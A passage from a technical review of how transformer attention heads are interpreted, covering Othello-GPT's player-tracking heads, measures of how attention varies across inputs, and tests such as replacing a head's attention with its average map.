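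The third head also supplied the tile from one move earlier in 20 other games that the author checked by hand. The fourth head supplied the tile from two moves earlier in several games.

For tiles from three or more moves earlier, the author offered only a conjecture. In all eight heads, the value part for a tile spikes at the move to that tile, so any head that attends to an old move could supply it. Three of the heads also spread their attention over every second move, without the steep decline of the third and fourth heads, but the author didn't trace an older move through them. Nanda and colleagues' experiment on A4 provides some of the missing evidence, because it covered games where A4 was played various numbers of moves earlier, and the heads' contributions depended on which player had moved there.

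The table counts heads from one, as Nanda and colleagues do. The research note counts from zero.

| First-layer head | Offsets it favours | Nanda and colleagues' label | How the note's author tested what it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mainly 1 | Yours | Traced tiles from one move earlier |
| 4 | Mainly 2 | Mine | Traced tiles from two moves earlier |
| 1 and 8 | 1, 3, 5, … | Yours | Examined the map and value part separately |
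| 7 | 2, 4, 6, … | Mine | Examined the map and value part separately |

(The note's summary names the sixth head instead of the seventh. Its main text and Nanda and colleagues' list both point to the seventh.)

Both studies used the same weights, so the table also shows which offsets Nanda and colleagues' labels refer to. Their "yours" heads favour odd offsets, which hold the moves of the player about to move. Hazineh and colleagues call such heads "mine", so the two teams' first-layer results appear reversed only because the names differ.

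The table also shows that the pattern families overlap. The third head is close to a previous-token head, but it also belongs to the alternating family because its weaker attention falls on the other odd offsets.

### Specific information from a flat map

Heads 2, 5 and 6 have no player label, but a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a role for them in one of the model's rules. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a second-layer neuron shifts the model's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". If B4 is empty, a first-layer neuron suppresses this shift.

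That first-layer neuron has to respond differently depending on whether B4 has appeared in the game. The three unlabelled heads provide that information. Their attention weights stay fairly constant, but their value parts have a large negative spike at B4's token. Fairly constant weights can work here because each tile appears at most once, so the weighted sum includes B4's contribution only if someone has moved there.

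The rule is only approximate. In six of the 50 test games, B4 or C4 was empty after A4 was played, and the second-layer neuron correctly stayed inactive. In another seven, one of those tiles was "mine", but the neuron responded anyway, and the model usually took longer to settle on the right colour. The author estimates that the rule explains 20–25% of one change in the model's reading of C4, at one move in one game. The rule is therefore a small part of how the model computes colours, but the heads' role in it is much more specific than their maps suggest.

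### Attention to the first token as information

A deeper head can attend to a particular move, wherever that move occurs in the game. *othello gpt 1* (2025), an account of a short research project, describes such a head in a separately trained model of Othello on a 6 × 6 board. The model has eight layers of eight heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers. One head in the third layer attends to the first token until a player moves to D5, and then attends to that move.

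This pattern first appeared in maps from two random games. The check in the weights used probe directions for "the latest move was D5" and "this is the first position", passed through the head's two circuits. In the QK circuit, later queries scored highest with a D5 key and second highest with the first position. In the OV circuit, a D5 key produced "D5 is not empty", while the first position produced "D5 is empty". Across 200 games, the single direction for whether D5 was empty accounted for more than half of the variance in the head's output.

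When D5 is played late in a game, most rows of this head's map would look like those of a first-token head. This head's attention to the first token adds evidence that D5 is still empty, whereas Chiu and colleagues suggested that a head may attend to the first token when it has nothing to contribute.

Some of the expected patterns appeared in the weights only after the author multiplied the first-position direction by ten, which the author thought necessary because of the model's bias terms. The author also couldn't explain why a third-layer head would compute whether D5 is empty when the first layer seems to have done so already.

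### What makes a head alternate

The OV circuit doesn't explain why a head attends to every second move. For that, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the earlier split of an attention score into content and position terms. The researchers trained their own Othello model, with six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They then learned a dictionary of features for the output of each attention layer and MLP. If the query position's vector is a sum of features f₁ + f₂ + … and the key position's is g₁ + g₂ + …, the score is

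s(i, j) = Qf₁ · Kg₁ + Qf₁ · Kg₂ + Qf₂ · Kg₁ + Qf₂ · Kg₂ + …

Each term belongs to one pair of features. For the second-layer head that attends from move 14 to move 13, position vectors and colour features both contribute. The key-side colour features come from both the heads and the MLP of the first layer.

The pattern therefore has several sources, and it could persist more weakly without one of them. But a single score can't explain why the head prefers move 13 to move 12. If their scores are 8 and 6, move 13 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention, but if both scores are 8, they get equal attention. To explain the alternation, we would have to show which terms differ between odd and even keys. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they analysed only particular inputs.

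In deeper layers, the original position vectors may matter less. *othello gpt 1* reports that in its 6 × 6 model they had no recognisable meaning by the input to the third layer. However, a new probe could identify the first position, the last position, and odd and even positions with 100% accuracy through most of the model, so a later head could still alternate by parity, using position information in a different form.

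### Copying colours between moves

Othello-GPT can't compute disc colours by updating the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues note that this would take about 60 layers, one for each move of a full game, and the model has eight. At each layer, a head can use only what previous layers have computed at earlier positions, so the heads have to combine many partly computed boards at once.

The labels "mine" and "yours" swap after every normal turn, so a head that copies a disc's colour from an odd offset must swap the label, while one that copies it from an even offset must keep it. One fixed OV circuit can't do both. This suggests why a model would have separate mine and theirs heads, since each can apply the same operation to every move it attends to.

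*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* found both operations in one randomly chosen game. At move 8, just after White had played, the researchers traced a third-layer feature that represented the colours of six tiles. They use "mine" for the player who has just moved. One head copied the colour of a white disc from move 6, leaving its label unchanged, and the colour of a newly flipped disc from move 8 itself. Another head copied the colours of three black discs from move 7, where they were "mine", and this contributed to a feature that marked them as the opponent's.

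For each of these contributions, the main head supplied 105–113% of the attention layer's total, so the combined effect of the other heads was slightly negative. The division of labour was clear in this game, but the three contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation. The researchers say that most of the rest came from features with the same or similar meanings.

They also found a less clear division, in which two first-layer heads both contributed to one feature that recorded a recent move. A label for either head would therefore describe only part of how the model produced that feature.

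### The previous colour circuit

The forum post based on a bachelor's thesis proposes a general version of this copying, called the "previous color circuit". In this account, mine and theirs heads copy each tile's colour from recent moves, giving extra weight to moves that flipped the tile. The MLP then adds the new disc and makes any new flips.

The extra weight depends on a direction in the residual stream that represents "this move flipped the tile". Nanda and colleagues found this direction with a linear probe and showed that the model uses it. When they edited the stream to remove the evidence of one flip, the model's errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.686 to 0.486 per case.

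The post illustrates the proposed circuit with tile D3 in one game, using the second layer at position 19, where White has just moved and Black is next. It appears to count positions from zero, so Black has the even positions and White the odd ones.

1. At position 16, Black's move flips D3 to black. The first layer records the flip there.
2. At position 18, the first layer's estimate is wrong and gives D3 as white. At position 19, the reading also begins as white.
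3. The second layer's heads collect D3's colour from earlier positions. Position 16 has the most influence because the tile flipped there, and the reading changes to black. This is correct for the board just before White's latest move.
4. White's latest move flips D3 again. An MLP neuron responds to a line of discs running from C2 through D3 to a new disc on F5, G6 or H7. It records the new flip and changes the reading to white.

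The change in step 3 is like a weighted vote. In this example with invented numbers, black counts as +1 and white as −1, and the attention weights at positions 18, 17 and 16, summed across the heads, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If positions 18 and 17 both signal white, together they contribute −0.8. If the flip makes position 16's black signal five times as strong, it contributes +1.0. The total is then +0.2, so the reading becomes black.

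Attention usually declines with distance, so a recent flip tends to outweigh an older one. The result approximates the tile's colour at its last flip, and information from other moves helps correct errors.

The author first tested the idea by passing the probe directions through the OV circuits of mine and theirs heads and comparing the outputs with the colour directions. The results mostly agreed with the hypothesis, although those for flipped and unflipped tiles were partly unexpected. "Flipped" had the largest effect on the colour the heads wrote. In the first four layers, different heads did this for different regions of the board, so heads with the same attention pattern could still carry different information.

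The second test measured how much of the real attention output the circuit could reproduce. Over 64,000 games, the author kept only the parts of the residual stream that represented "mine", "yours" and "flipped", plus the stream's average, then compared the colours that the probes read from the attention layers' output with those from the full model, leaving out empty tiles.

| Information kept | Agreement with the real attention output |
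|---|---|
| Colour and flips, all cases | 0.818 |
| Colour and flips, best combinations of layer, position and tile | Up to 0.97 |
| Flips without colour | 0.768 |

These figures measure agreement with the model's own attention layers, which can be wrong about the board. Guessing between two equally common colours would give about 0.5, so the circuit captures a substantial part of what the heads do. Most of that comes from the flips, and colour adds only five percentage points. A more complete version might do better, because the author accidentally left out the direction for a newly placed disc, but the author still concluded that the real mechanism is more complicated and that the circuit is a rough approximation.

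Step 4 has weaker support as a general account. The author identified neurons that seemed to follow simple flipping rules, then replaced the activity of all neurons irrelevant to a given move with averages. Keeping only the relevant neurons predicted flips no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unchanged. The D3 neuron worked in this test, but the rules did not explain flips in general.

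### Mixed information in deeper layers

In the D3 example, position 16 supplies the colour of D3, although the token at that position represents a different tile. Each layer mixes more information between positions, so attention to a position becomes a less reliable guide to which input tokens matter.

Pascual and colleagues measured this effect in BERT. They used gradients to estimate how strongly a head's output responds to a small change in each token, then expressed each token's result as a share of the total. They did this twice for every head, once with the vectors the head received from the previous layer and once with the original input tokens. They limited the texts to 64 tokens because, in longer texts, different attention maps can produce the same head output.

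The shares based on the previous layer closely matched the attention maps, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. For shares based on the original tokens, the correlation fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

The visible patterns also changed when Pascual and colleagues traced the contributions back to the original tokens. The vertical stripes faded because BERT's special markers had already collected information from much of the text. Diagonal patterns also faded, although nearby tokens still tended to contribute most. Block patterns survived in the early layers, because tokens there had mainly exchanged information within their own block, but were absent after the fourth layer.

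BERT attends in both directions and Othello-GPT only backwards, so the exact figures may not apply to Othello-GPT. But Othello-GPT's layers also mix information between positions, as Chiu and colleagues assume in their explanation of last heads.

### From pattern family to content

The evidence supports some inferences from pattern families much better than others:

| Pattern | Likely guess about content | What the evidence supports |
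|---|---|---|
| Offset 1 or 2, first layer | The tile from one or two moves earlier | Correct in the games checked |
| Alternating moves, first layer | The tiles one player has taken | The weights fit, and so does the experiment on A4 |
| Alternating moves, deeper layers | One player's moves | Incomplete, because the heads also carry the colours of other tiles |
| First token | Nothing useful | Wrong for the D5 head in the 6 × 6 model |
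| Nearly flat | Nothing specific | Wrong for three first-layer heads in Othello-GPT |

The guesses work best in the first layer because each position there contains only its own token and position vector. Even in that layer, a head with a flat attention map may be worth examining, since its value weights can still pick out a single tile.

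## What averaging over inputs hides

A switching head puts all its attention on the previous token for half of its inputs and on the token three positions back for the other half. A splitting head divides its attention evenly between those two tokens on every input.

| Head | Inputs | Weight at offset 1 | Weight at offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Half | 1 | 0 |
| Switching | Other half | 0 | 1 |
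| Switching | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Splitting | All | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averaged maps are identical, although the switching head attends to one source on each input and the splitting head always mixes two. A template score for previous-token heads averages the same weights, so it would be 0.5 for both heads.

Averaging also hides rare behaviour. No attention weight can exceed 1, so something a head does on 5% of inputs adds at most 0.05 to any entry of its averaged map, which is barely visible on Davis and Sukthankar's grey scale. If those inputs are split evenly among ten different key positions, it adds at most 0.005 to each. The behaviour could still determine the model's prediction on those inputs.

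### Measuring variation

The simplest measure of what the average leaves out is the variance of each entry over the n inputs:

V(i, j) = [(A₁(i, j) − Ā(i, j))² + … + (Aₙ(i, j) − Ā(i, j))²] ÷ n

The switching head's weights are always 0.5 away from their averages, so the variance at both entries is 0.25, the highest possible for a number between 0 and 1. The splitting head's variance is 0.

Variance is biased towards heads with large weights. Suppose a head in an Othello model spreads its attention evenly over one player's moves, giving 15 moves a weight of 0.067 each in row 30. If the head followed Black in half of the games and White in the rest, each weight in the row would be 0.067 in half of the games and 0 in the other half, with a variance of 0.0011. The head would change its behaviour as completely as the switching head does, but its variance would be more than 200 times smaller.

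Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Li, Tai and colleagues used to test their compact maps, doesn't have this problem. To measure variation, a researcher can compare each input's row with the averaged row:

K(i) = average over inputs of [A(i, 1) ln(A(i, 1) ÷ Ā(i, 1)) + … + A(i, i) ln(A(i, i) ÷ Ā(i, i))]

K(i) also equals the entropy of the averaged row minus the average entropy of the individual rows, so it measures how much of the averaged row's entropy comes from averaging. It is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for the switching head and 0 for the splitting head. For the Othello head that alternates between players, it is also 0.69, however many moves the head spreads its attention over.

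KL divergence, by contrast, gives more weight to variation at keys that receive little attention on average. When the weights vary only slightly, K(i) is approximately the sum of V(i, j) ÷ (2Ā(i, j)) over the row, so the same variance counts fifty times as much at a key with an average weight of 0.01 as at one with an average weight of 0.5. This makes the measure good at detecting rare behaviour but also sensitive to small fluctuations at keys the head hardly uses. Reversing the comparison, to measure from the average to each input, could give a very large score to a head that nearly ignored a key on one input, because the formula would divide by a weight close to zero.

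Vig and Belinkov (2019) used a third measure on GPT-2 small in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They summed the absolute differences between each weight and its average, then divided by twice the total attention to get a score between 0 and 1. The table compares the three measures on one row.

| Head | Largest variance | KL divergence (nats) | Vig and Belinkov's measure |
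|---|---|---|---|
| Always splits evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset 1 on half of inputs, offset 3 on half | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Offset 1 on 95% of inputs, offset 3 on 5% | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| One player's 15 moves on half, the other's on half | 0.0011 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Vig and Belinkov had practical reasons for their choice. On average, GPT-2 directed 57% of its attention to the first token, apparently as a default when no other token was relevant, so they removed that attention before measuring. Most of the remaining weights were close to zero, so many content-sensitive heads had very low variance. The rows also no longer summed to one, so they couldn't be compared as probability distributions. Removing first-token attention would be riskier in a game model, where it can carry information, as it does for the D5 head in the 6 × 6 Othello model.

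In GPT-2, a previous-token head had the lowest variability, at 0.004, and also matched English grammar best. About 42% of its attention connected words in a direct grammatical relation, because neighbouring words are often related. A researcher who looked only at the match with grammar could have mistaken a fixed positional pattern for sensitivity to syntax.

All three measures ignore the OV circuit, so they also count variation in attention between tokens from which the head copies almost nothing. Variation in attention is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. For example, Li, Tai and colleagues used attention statistics from a sample of inputs when choosing which heads to freeze.

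### How constant the Othello maps are

The forum post based on a bachelor's thesis describes attention in Othello-GPT as "almost constant" across inputs. It reports a variance of 0.0007 across 200 games, averaged over the heads, but doesn't explain how the variance combines entries of the attention maps or compare the figure with anything. The comparisons below are simple arithmetic and don't come from the post.

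A variance of 0.0007 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026. In a 59-token game, each of a map's 59 rows sums to 1 and the map has 1,770 unmasked entries, so the average weight is about 0.033. The standard deviation is therefore almost as large as the average weight. If the variance was calculated over masked entries too, which are always zero, the variance of the unmasked entries alone would be about 0.0014 and their standard deviation about 0.037, which is larger than the average weight.

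This makes "almost constant" sound wrong, but the average weight isn't the only reasonable yardstick. Many heads concentrate on a few recent moves, where a variation of 0.026 is small compared with the weights. We can also ask what variance a much less constant head would have:

| Hypothetical head in a 59-token game | Average variance, unmasked entries |
|---|---|
| Same map in every game | 0 |
| Follows one player's moves evenly, but swaps players in 9% of games | 0.0007 |
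| Does the same, but swaps players in half of games | 0.0021 |
| Picks one key at random in every row of every game | 0.031 |

The last head has the highest possible average variance. The reported figure is about 2% of that maximum, which supports the post's description. But the second row shows that a head could change from "mine" to "theirs" in one game out of eleven and still match the figure exactly.

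Pooling across heads hides even more. If 63 of the model's 64 heads had the same map in every game and the other head picked its keys at random, the average would be only 0.0005. Hazineh and colleagues' percentages suggest that variation is uneven in their model, since heads kept their labels much more consistently in the third layer than in the last two.

The figure also doesn't show whether mine and theirs heads track the player or parity, because a pass usually affects late rows, where evenly spread weights are smallest. In row 55, a head that swapped players in half of the games would have a variance of about 0.0003 at each entry, less than half of the reported average. The swap would be clearer in a narrower head, but the figure pools narrow heads with broad ones.

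The description is probably fair for most heads in most games. To support it for all 64, the author would have to report the variation separately for each head, preferably as KL divergence or relative to the size of the weights.

### Sorting the inputs first

Researchers can recover some of what an average hides by sorting the inputs into groups and averaging each group separately. The variance of an entry is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. If the groups account for all the variation, the variance within each group is zero.

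*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a clear example in models small enough to test on every possible input. Each input has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model has to predict the name that appeared only once. The answer is John after "John Mary Mary" and Mary after "John Mary John". These two templates and six names give 60 inputs.

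A model with one layer and one head failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. A one-layer model with two heads solved every case. At the final marker, the first head attends to the opening two names under both templates. The second head attends to the third name and to whichever opening name isn't repeated.

Averaged over all 60 inputs, the second head seems to attend to all three names. If, to simplify, it gives half of its attention to the third name and half to the unrepeated one, each opening name has an average weight of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625. All of that variance is between the templates, because each name's weight is always 0.5 under one template and 0 under the other. The overall average doesn't show which opening name the head attends to in each input, which is the information that identifies the correct answer.

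Adhikari also replaced the vectors of all six names with their average, so that the heads could no longer distinguish the names. The first head's map changed little, which suggests that it relies on position. The second head attended mainly to the third name, so its choice between the opening names must depend on content.

In a two-layer model with one head per layer, both layers also had different averaged maps for the two templates. In the first layer, the final marker always attends to both opening names, so its row could look purely positional. The maps differ in the third name's row, which favours a different opening name under each template. (The paper uses its template labels inconsistently, so it isn't clear whether the third name favours its own earlier copy.) The second layer depends heavily on the first layer's output. When Adhikari subtracted that output from the input to the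 second layer's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%.

In these models, a single attention map can contain one row that is nearly the same on every input and another that changes with the input, so one label for the whole head would hide this difference. The models have no MLPs, and Adhikari trained them on a single artificial task, so they don't show how common such heads are.

### Variation between board positions

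The right way to group inputs is less obvious for a chess or Othello model than for text built from two sentence templates. *Chessformer* instead uses correlation to measure how consistent attention scores are between boards. For the same head and query square, the geometric part of Maia-3's scores is much more consistent than the part from queries and keys.

The model's developers also compared rows for different query squares on the same board, where the order is reversed:

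| Rows compared | Geometric part | Query-key part |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different boards | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different query squares, same board | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part depends mostly on the query square, while the query-key part depends mostly on the board. In one example, the query square is c1, where a white rook stands. The geometric part favours squares a rook's move away, and the query-key part favours important pieces. Together they make c1 attend to a pinned black knight on c5. Averaging over many boards would preserve the rook pattern, but it would replace the attention to the knight with a map of where important pieces usually stand.

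For comparison, a switching head that put all its attention on one square for half of the boards and on another square for the rest would have an average correlation between boards of about 0.49. This is because the correlation would be 1 for pairs of boards where the head attended to the same square and just below 0 for the other pairs.

Correlation has its own biases. It ignores any constant added to a row of scores, which is reasonable because softmax does too. But it also ignores scale, so doubling every score leaves the correlation at 1 even though the attention becomes much sharper. A nearly flat row with a little random noise has a correlation near 0, although the attention hardly changes. The published figures are also averages over all heads, so they don't show whether a few heads account for most of the variation. And because they describe the two parts separately, the consistency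 of the combined attention is unknown.

A model for another board game provides figures for a single head. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a 15.35-million-parameter network to play a strategy game in which each player has to find and capture the opponent's base, called a general. Most of the board is hidden. The network divides the board into 3 × 3-cell patches, with one token per patch.

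The researchers tracked where one head's attention from a value token peaked across 2,048 games, or 1.5 million turns. The token presumably helps the network estimate who will win.

| Phase of the game | Peak on the enemy general's patch | Peak within one patch of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% of turns | 23% |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |

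The general's location changes from game to game, so an averaged attention map would be blurred even in the last phase, when the head locates the general almost every time. A random guess would be on the right patch 1.6% of the time and within one patch 12% of the time. In one game, the attention began as a broad band at a plausible distance from the player's own base, then narrowed after the first contact.

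This head's attention varies greatly, but "attends to where the enemy general might be" could describe it in all three phases. Large variation is therefore weak evidence that a head has several functions. Straka and colleagues caution that their results don't establish whether the head affects the network's moves. They also noticed that many other heads seemed to change function at events such as the first contact or the first capture of a castle, though they gave no counts.

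### Subtracting the average

An average can also help reveal the behaviour it hides. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes GPT-style models trained on sequences from artificial grammars, which build text out of nested phrases. The heads' attention depended strongly on offset, and different heads favoured different distances. The researchers calculated each head's average weight at every offset and subtracted it from the weights on individual inputs:

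B(i, j) = A(i, j) − average weight at offset i − j

The attention left after subtracting the positional part was strongest at tokens where a phrase ended, and it dropped sharply even one token away. A position-by-position average would tend to blur this pattern. The subtraction made it visible without a template for individual heads, although the researchers still had to know where phrases ended to recognise it.

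The average a researcher subtracts determines what counts as variation. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged by token instead of position. For each pair of vocabulary entries, such as "was" and "October", they calculated how much attention a head usually sends from one to the other. They then measured how far the head's output in a particular text differed from the output these averages predicted.

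By this measure, a perfect previous-token head can vary a lot, even though its position-by-position variance is zero. It sends all its attention from "was" to "October" when the words are adjacent and none when they are farther apart, so the average for that pair predicts its attention poorly. Consistent with this, when Adler and colleagues ranked heads by their departure from the average, positional heads stood out, along with heads already known for learning from context.

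Their measure splits a departure into two parts, unusual attention and unusual content at the tokens the head attends to. Attention maps omit the second part, so a head with an identical map on every input could still score highly on it. The measure would suit the deeper layers of Othello-GPT, where each position holds mixed information.

### A previous-token head that does more

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their most detailed example is L1H1, the second head in the second layer (they count from zero). On average, it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, which by that measure makes it the model's clearest previous-token head.

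The average doesn't show whether the head gives the previous token 60% of its attention every time, or nearly all of it on some inputs and little on others. It also doesn't explain the remaining 40%. The team split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along one output direction. They trained the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few on any input, and so that removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, barely changes the model's output.

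In this layer, the procedure found 15 working pieces in the query weights and 48 in the key weights. An attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of one query piece and one key piece, much like the earlier sum over pairs of features in an Othello model. Because this layer uses rotary position embedding, each pair's contribution can also depend on the offset between the query and key positions.

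| Query piece | Key piece | What the pair does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316, active almost everywhere | 329, active almost everywhere | Increases attention to recent tokens | Strongest in L1H1, but also in most other heads of the layer |
| 316 | 119, active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words | Increases attention to syntax boundaries | Almost every head, at different distances |
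| 308, active on "is" and similar verbs | 218, active on "it" | Links the verb to an earlier "it" | Mainly L1H3, and to a lesser extent L1H5 |
| 308 | 485, active mainly on "there", also on "here" and "it" | Links the verb to these words | Mainly L1H3, and to a lesser extent L1H5 |

The first pair explains the previous-token pattern. Pieces 316 and 329 matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and their joint contribution is large at small offsets and weak or negative at longer ones. The pair acts in several heads at once, so the label "previous-token head" describes the one where this behaviour is strongest. The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, so they don't seem to be copies of each other. This may let the layer carry more information from recent tokens than a single head could, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

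The second pair accounts for some of L1H1's other attention. Piece 119 matters on only 16% of tokens, so the pair's effect depends on the text, and an averaged map would blur it. In L1H1, the pair mainly seems to make punctuation and other boundary tokens attend more to themselves. L1H0 and L1H5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and L1H4 can attend to them from much farther away. This could help the model close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation, but the team didn't trace how later layers use the information.

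Bushnaq and colleagues tested their account by removing individual query pieces and averaging the heads' attention over a set of prompts. Removing piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that the heads' previous-token behaviour has a common source, which labelling each head by eye would not have revealed.

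Piece 316 takes part in attention to syntax boundaries as well as to the recent past, so removing it affects more than one behaviour. A narrower test removed only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the scores on individual prompts. Attention to the recent past disappeared in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Both tests measure changes in attention, so they don't show how much the model's predictions depend on it.

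The absence of an effect for the other pieces may also be misleading, because the team measured average attention. Piece 308 matters mainly when a verb such as "is" follows "it" or "there". If it directed half of a head's attention on one query in fifty, removing it would change the average weight at any offset by no more than 0.01, even if all of that attention moved elsewhere. Individual prompts show that the effect is real but often too broad. For example, a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

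### Heads with several jobs

L1H1 suggests that a head can combine behaviours, but the tests on it don't measure how much each behaviour contributes to the model's predictions. A forum post provides that kind of evidence for head 1.4 in another small language model, which has four layers and no MLPs. The post uses about five million rows of the head's attention, collected from 5,000 samples of web text and code. A row was labelled only if simple behaviours explained at least 95% of its attention.

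The most common behaviour was attention to a few recent tokens, followed by inactive rows, in which the head attended to markers at the start or end of a text. Many rows remained unlabelled, including about 87% of those for newlines followed by three or seven spaces. In the examples the authors looked at, these tokens often attended to an earlier newline with a larger indentation. The same head could also act as an induction head.

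They then wrote prompts for three of these behaviours. In each prompt, they forced the head to attend only to the start marker at the one position where the behaviour mattered.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, normal model | Correct top prediction, altered head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attention to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attention to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

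The average probability of the correct token also fell in all three cases, from 0.28 to 0.09, from 0.55 to 0.11, and from 0.87 to 0.40. Altering the head at other positions had little effect. The model therefore uses the same head for at least three purposes. An averaged map would probably look like that of a previous-token head, since attention to recent tokens is the most common behaviour, but the top prediction depended on that behaviour least. The prompts were short templates designed to bring out each behaviour, so the percentages don't show how much the head matters in ordinary text.

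Heads like this may be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a few simpler features, on the attention layers' outputs, then examined the role of every head. A forum post using this approach counted only 9% of heads as plausibly having a single role and another 5% as mostly having one. It warned that even these heads could have other roles, because it covered only the ten most prominent features for each.

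A head can have several roles even if its attention map stays the same between inputs, so these estimates don't mean that 90% of heads have maps that change. For example, a head that always attended to the previous token could copy names, punctuation and verb endings, which would count as several roles when judged by its output. Conversely, a head with a highly variable map may copy the same kind of information every time. Researchers would have to measure variation in the maps themselves to estimate how many averaged maps are misleading.

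*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to count a head's jobs. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model, as helping to measure line length by attending from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text, the head also connected the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports treating them as different jobs.

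Averaging this head's attention by position would make it resemble a weak previous-token head. The tokens of a year are adjacent, as are the pieces of the long word in the example, so both behaviours add weight at offset 1. The distance between newlines varies with line length, so attention between newlines would be spread over many offsets. The averaged map would give little sign of the behaviour researchers first noticed in this head.

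Another head in the same model first drew attention for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it helped the model repeat relevant earlier information, for example when classifying a passage's sentiment or continuing a dialogue. This time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single, more general function, but they aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the function precisely enough to test it on every input.

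## Replacing a head's attention with its average

Variance and KL divergence measure how much a head's map changes between inputs, but not whether the model's predictions depend on those changes. To find out, a researcher can run the model with the head's weights fixed at their average:

r̄ᵢ = Ā(i, 1)v₁ + … + Ā(i, i)vᵢ

The values v still come from the current input, so the head can copy different information each time, but always from the same positions and in the same proportions. If the predictions hardly change, the averaged map captures the part of the head's attention that matters for them.

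Suppose the value is 1 at offset 1 and 5 at offset 3. The switching head described earlier attends to one of these tokens on each input, so its weighted sum is 1 or 5. Fixing its weights at 0.5 and 0.5 makes the sum always 3. The splitting head's sum is 3 with or without the replacement. So the test distinguishes the two heads even though their averaged maps are identical. But if both values were 3, the switching head would pass too. Passing shows only that any variation in the head's attention didn't matter on the inputs tested.

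*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a different ablation, in which the researchers record every attention map, set one head's output to zero, and rerun the model with the recorded maps. This keeps each input's own attention and removes what the head copies, so it can't test the effect of replacing a head's attention with its average.

### Fixed patterns in translation models

In 2020, two teams trained translation models with attention patterns that depended only on position. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

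In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer. The encoder is the half of the model that reads the source sentence. Three heads attended only to the current, previous or next token, and four covered wider stretches of the sentence. After training on 2.9 million sentence pairs, the English–German model scored 24.63, compared with 25.02 for a normal model and 23.87 for one with a single learned head per encoder layer. Fixing the eighth head as well made almost no difference. With less training data, fixed patterns raised the Vietnamese–English score from 26.15 to 29.16.

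*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced the learned self-attention in both halves of a translation model with fixed weights. Each head's weights followed a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. The English–Romanian model scored 32.9, compared with 33.0 for a normal model and 27.0 for one with no self-attention. Mixing nearby tokens in fixed proportions therefore gave nearly all the benefit of self-attention. Also fixing the cross-attention, which links the translation to the source sentence, reduced the English–German score from 30.3 to 21.1.

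Both teams fixed the patterns before training, so their models could not learn to depend on input-specific attention in those heads. The results show that a model can learn to translate without it, but not that the heads of a normally trained model have constant attention patterns.

### PAPA

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested models already trained with normal attention. Its method, PAPA, replaces each head's attention map with that head's average map over a set of texts. The researchers applied it to two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all of which read a whole text at once. To line up positions between inputs, they always put the end marker in the last position and, in two-sentence tasks, the separator in the middle.

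The team kept the models' weights frozen and trained a small classifier on their internal vectors for each of six tasks. Replacing every attention map with its average reduced the scores by 8% on average. Replacing half of the maps usually made little difference and sometimes improved the scores. To choose that half, the team first let each head use a learned mixture of its real and averaged maps, then replaced the maps of the heads that relied least on the real one.

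The 8% is an average, and tasks differed widely. The table gives results for the smaller RoBERTa model. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, is the share of the heads' benefit that remained with averaged maps.

| Task | Real maps | Averaged maps | Heads removed | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
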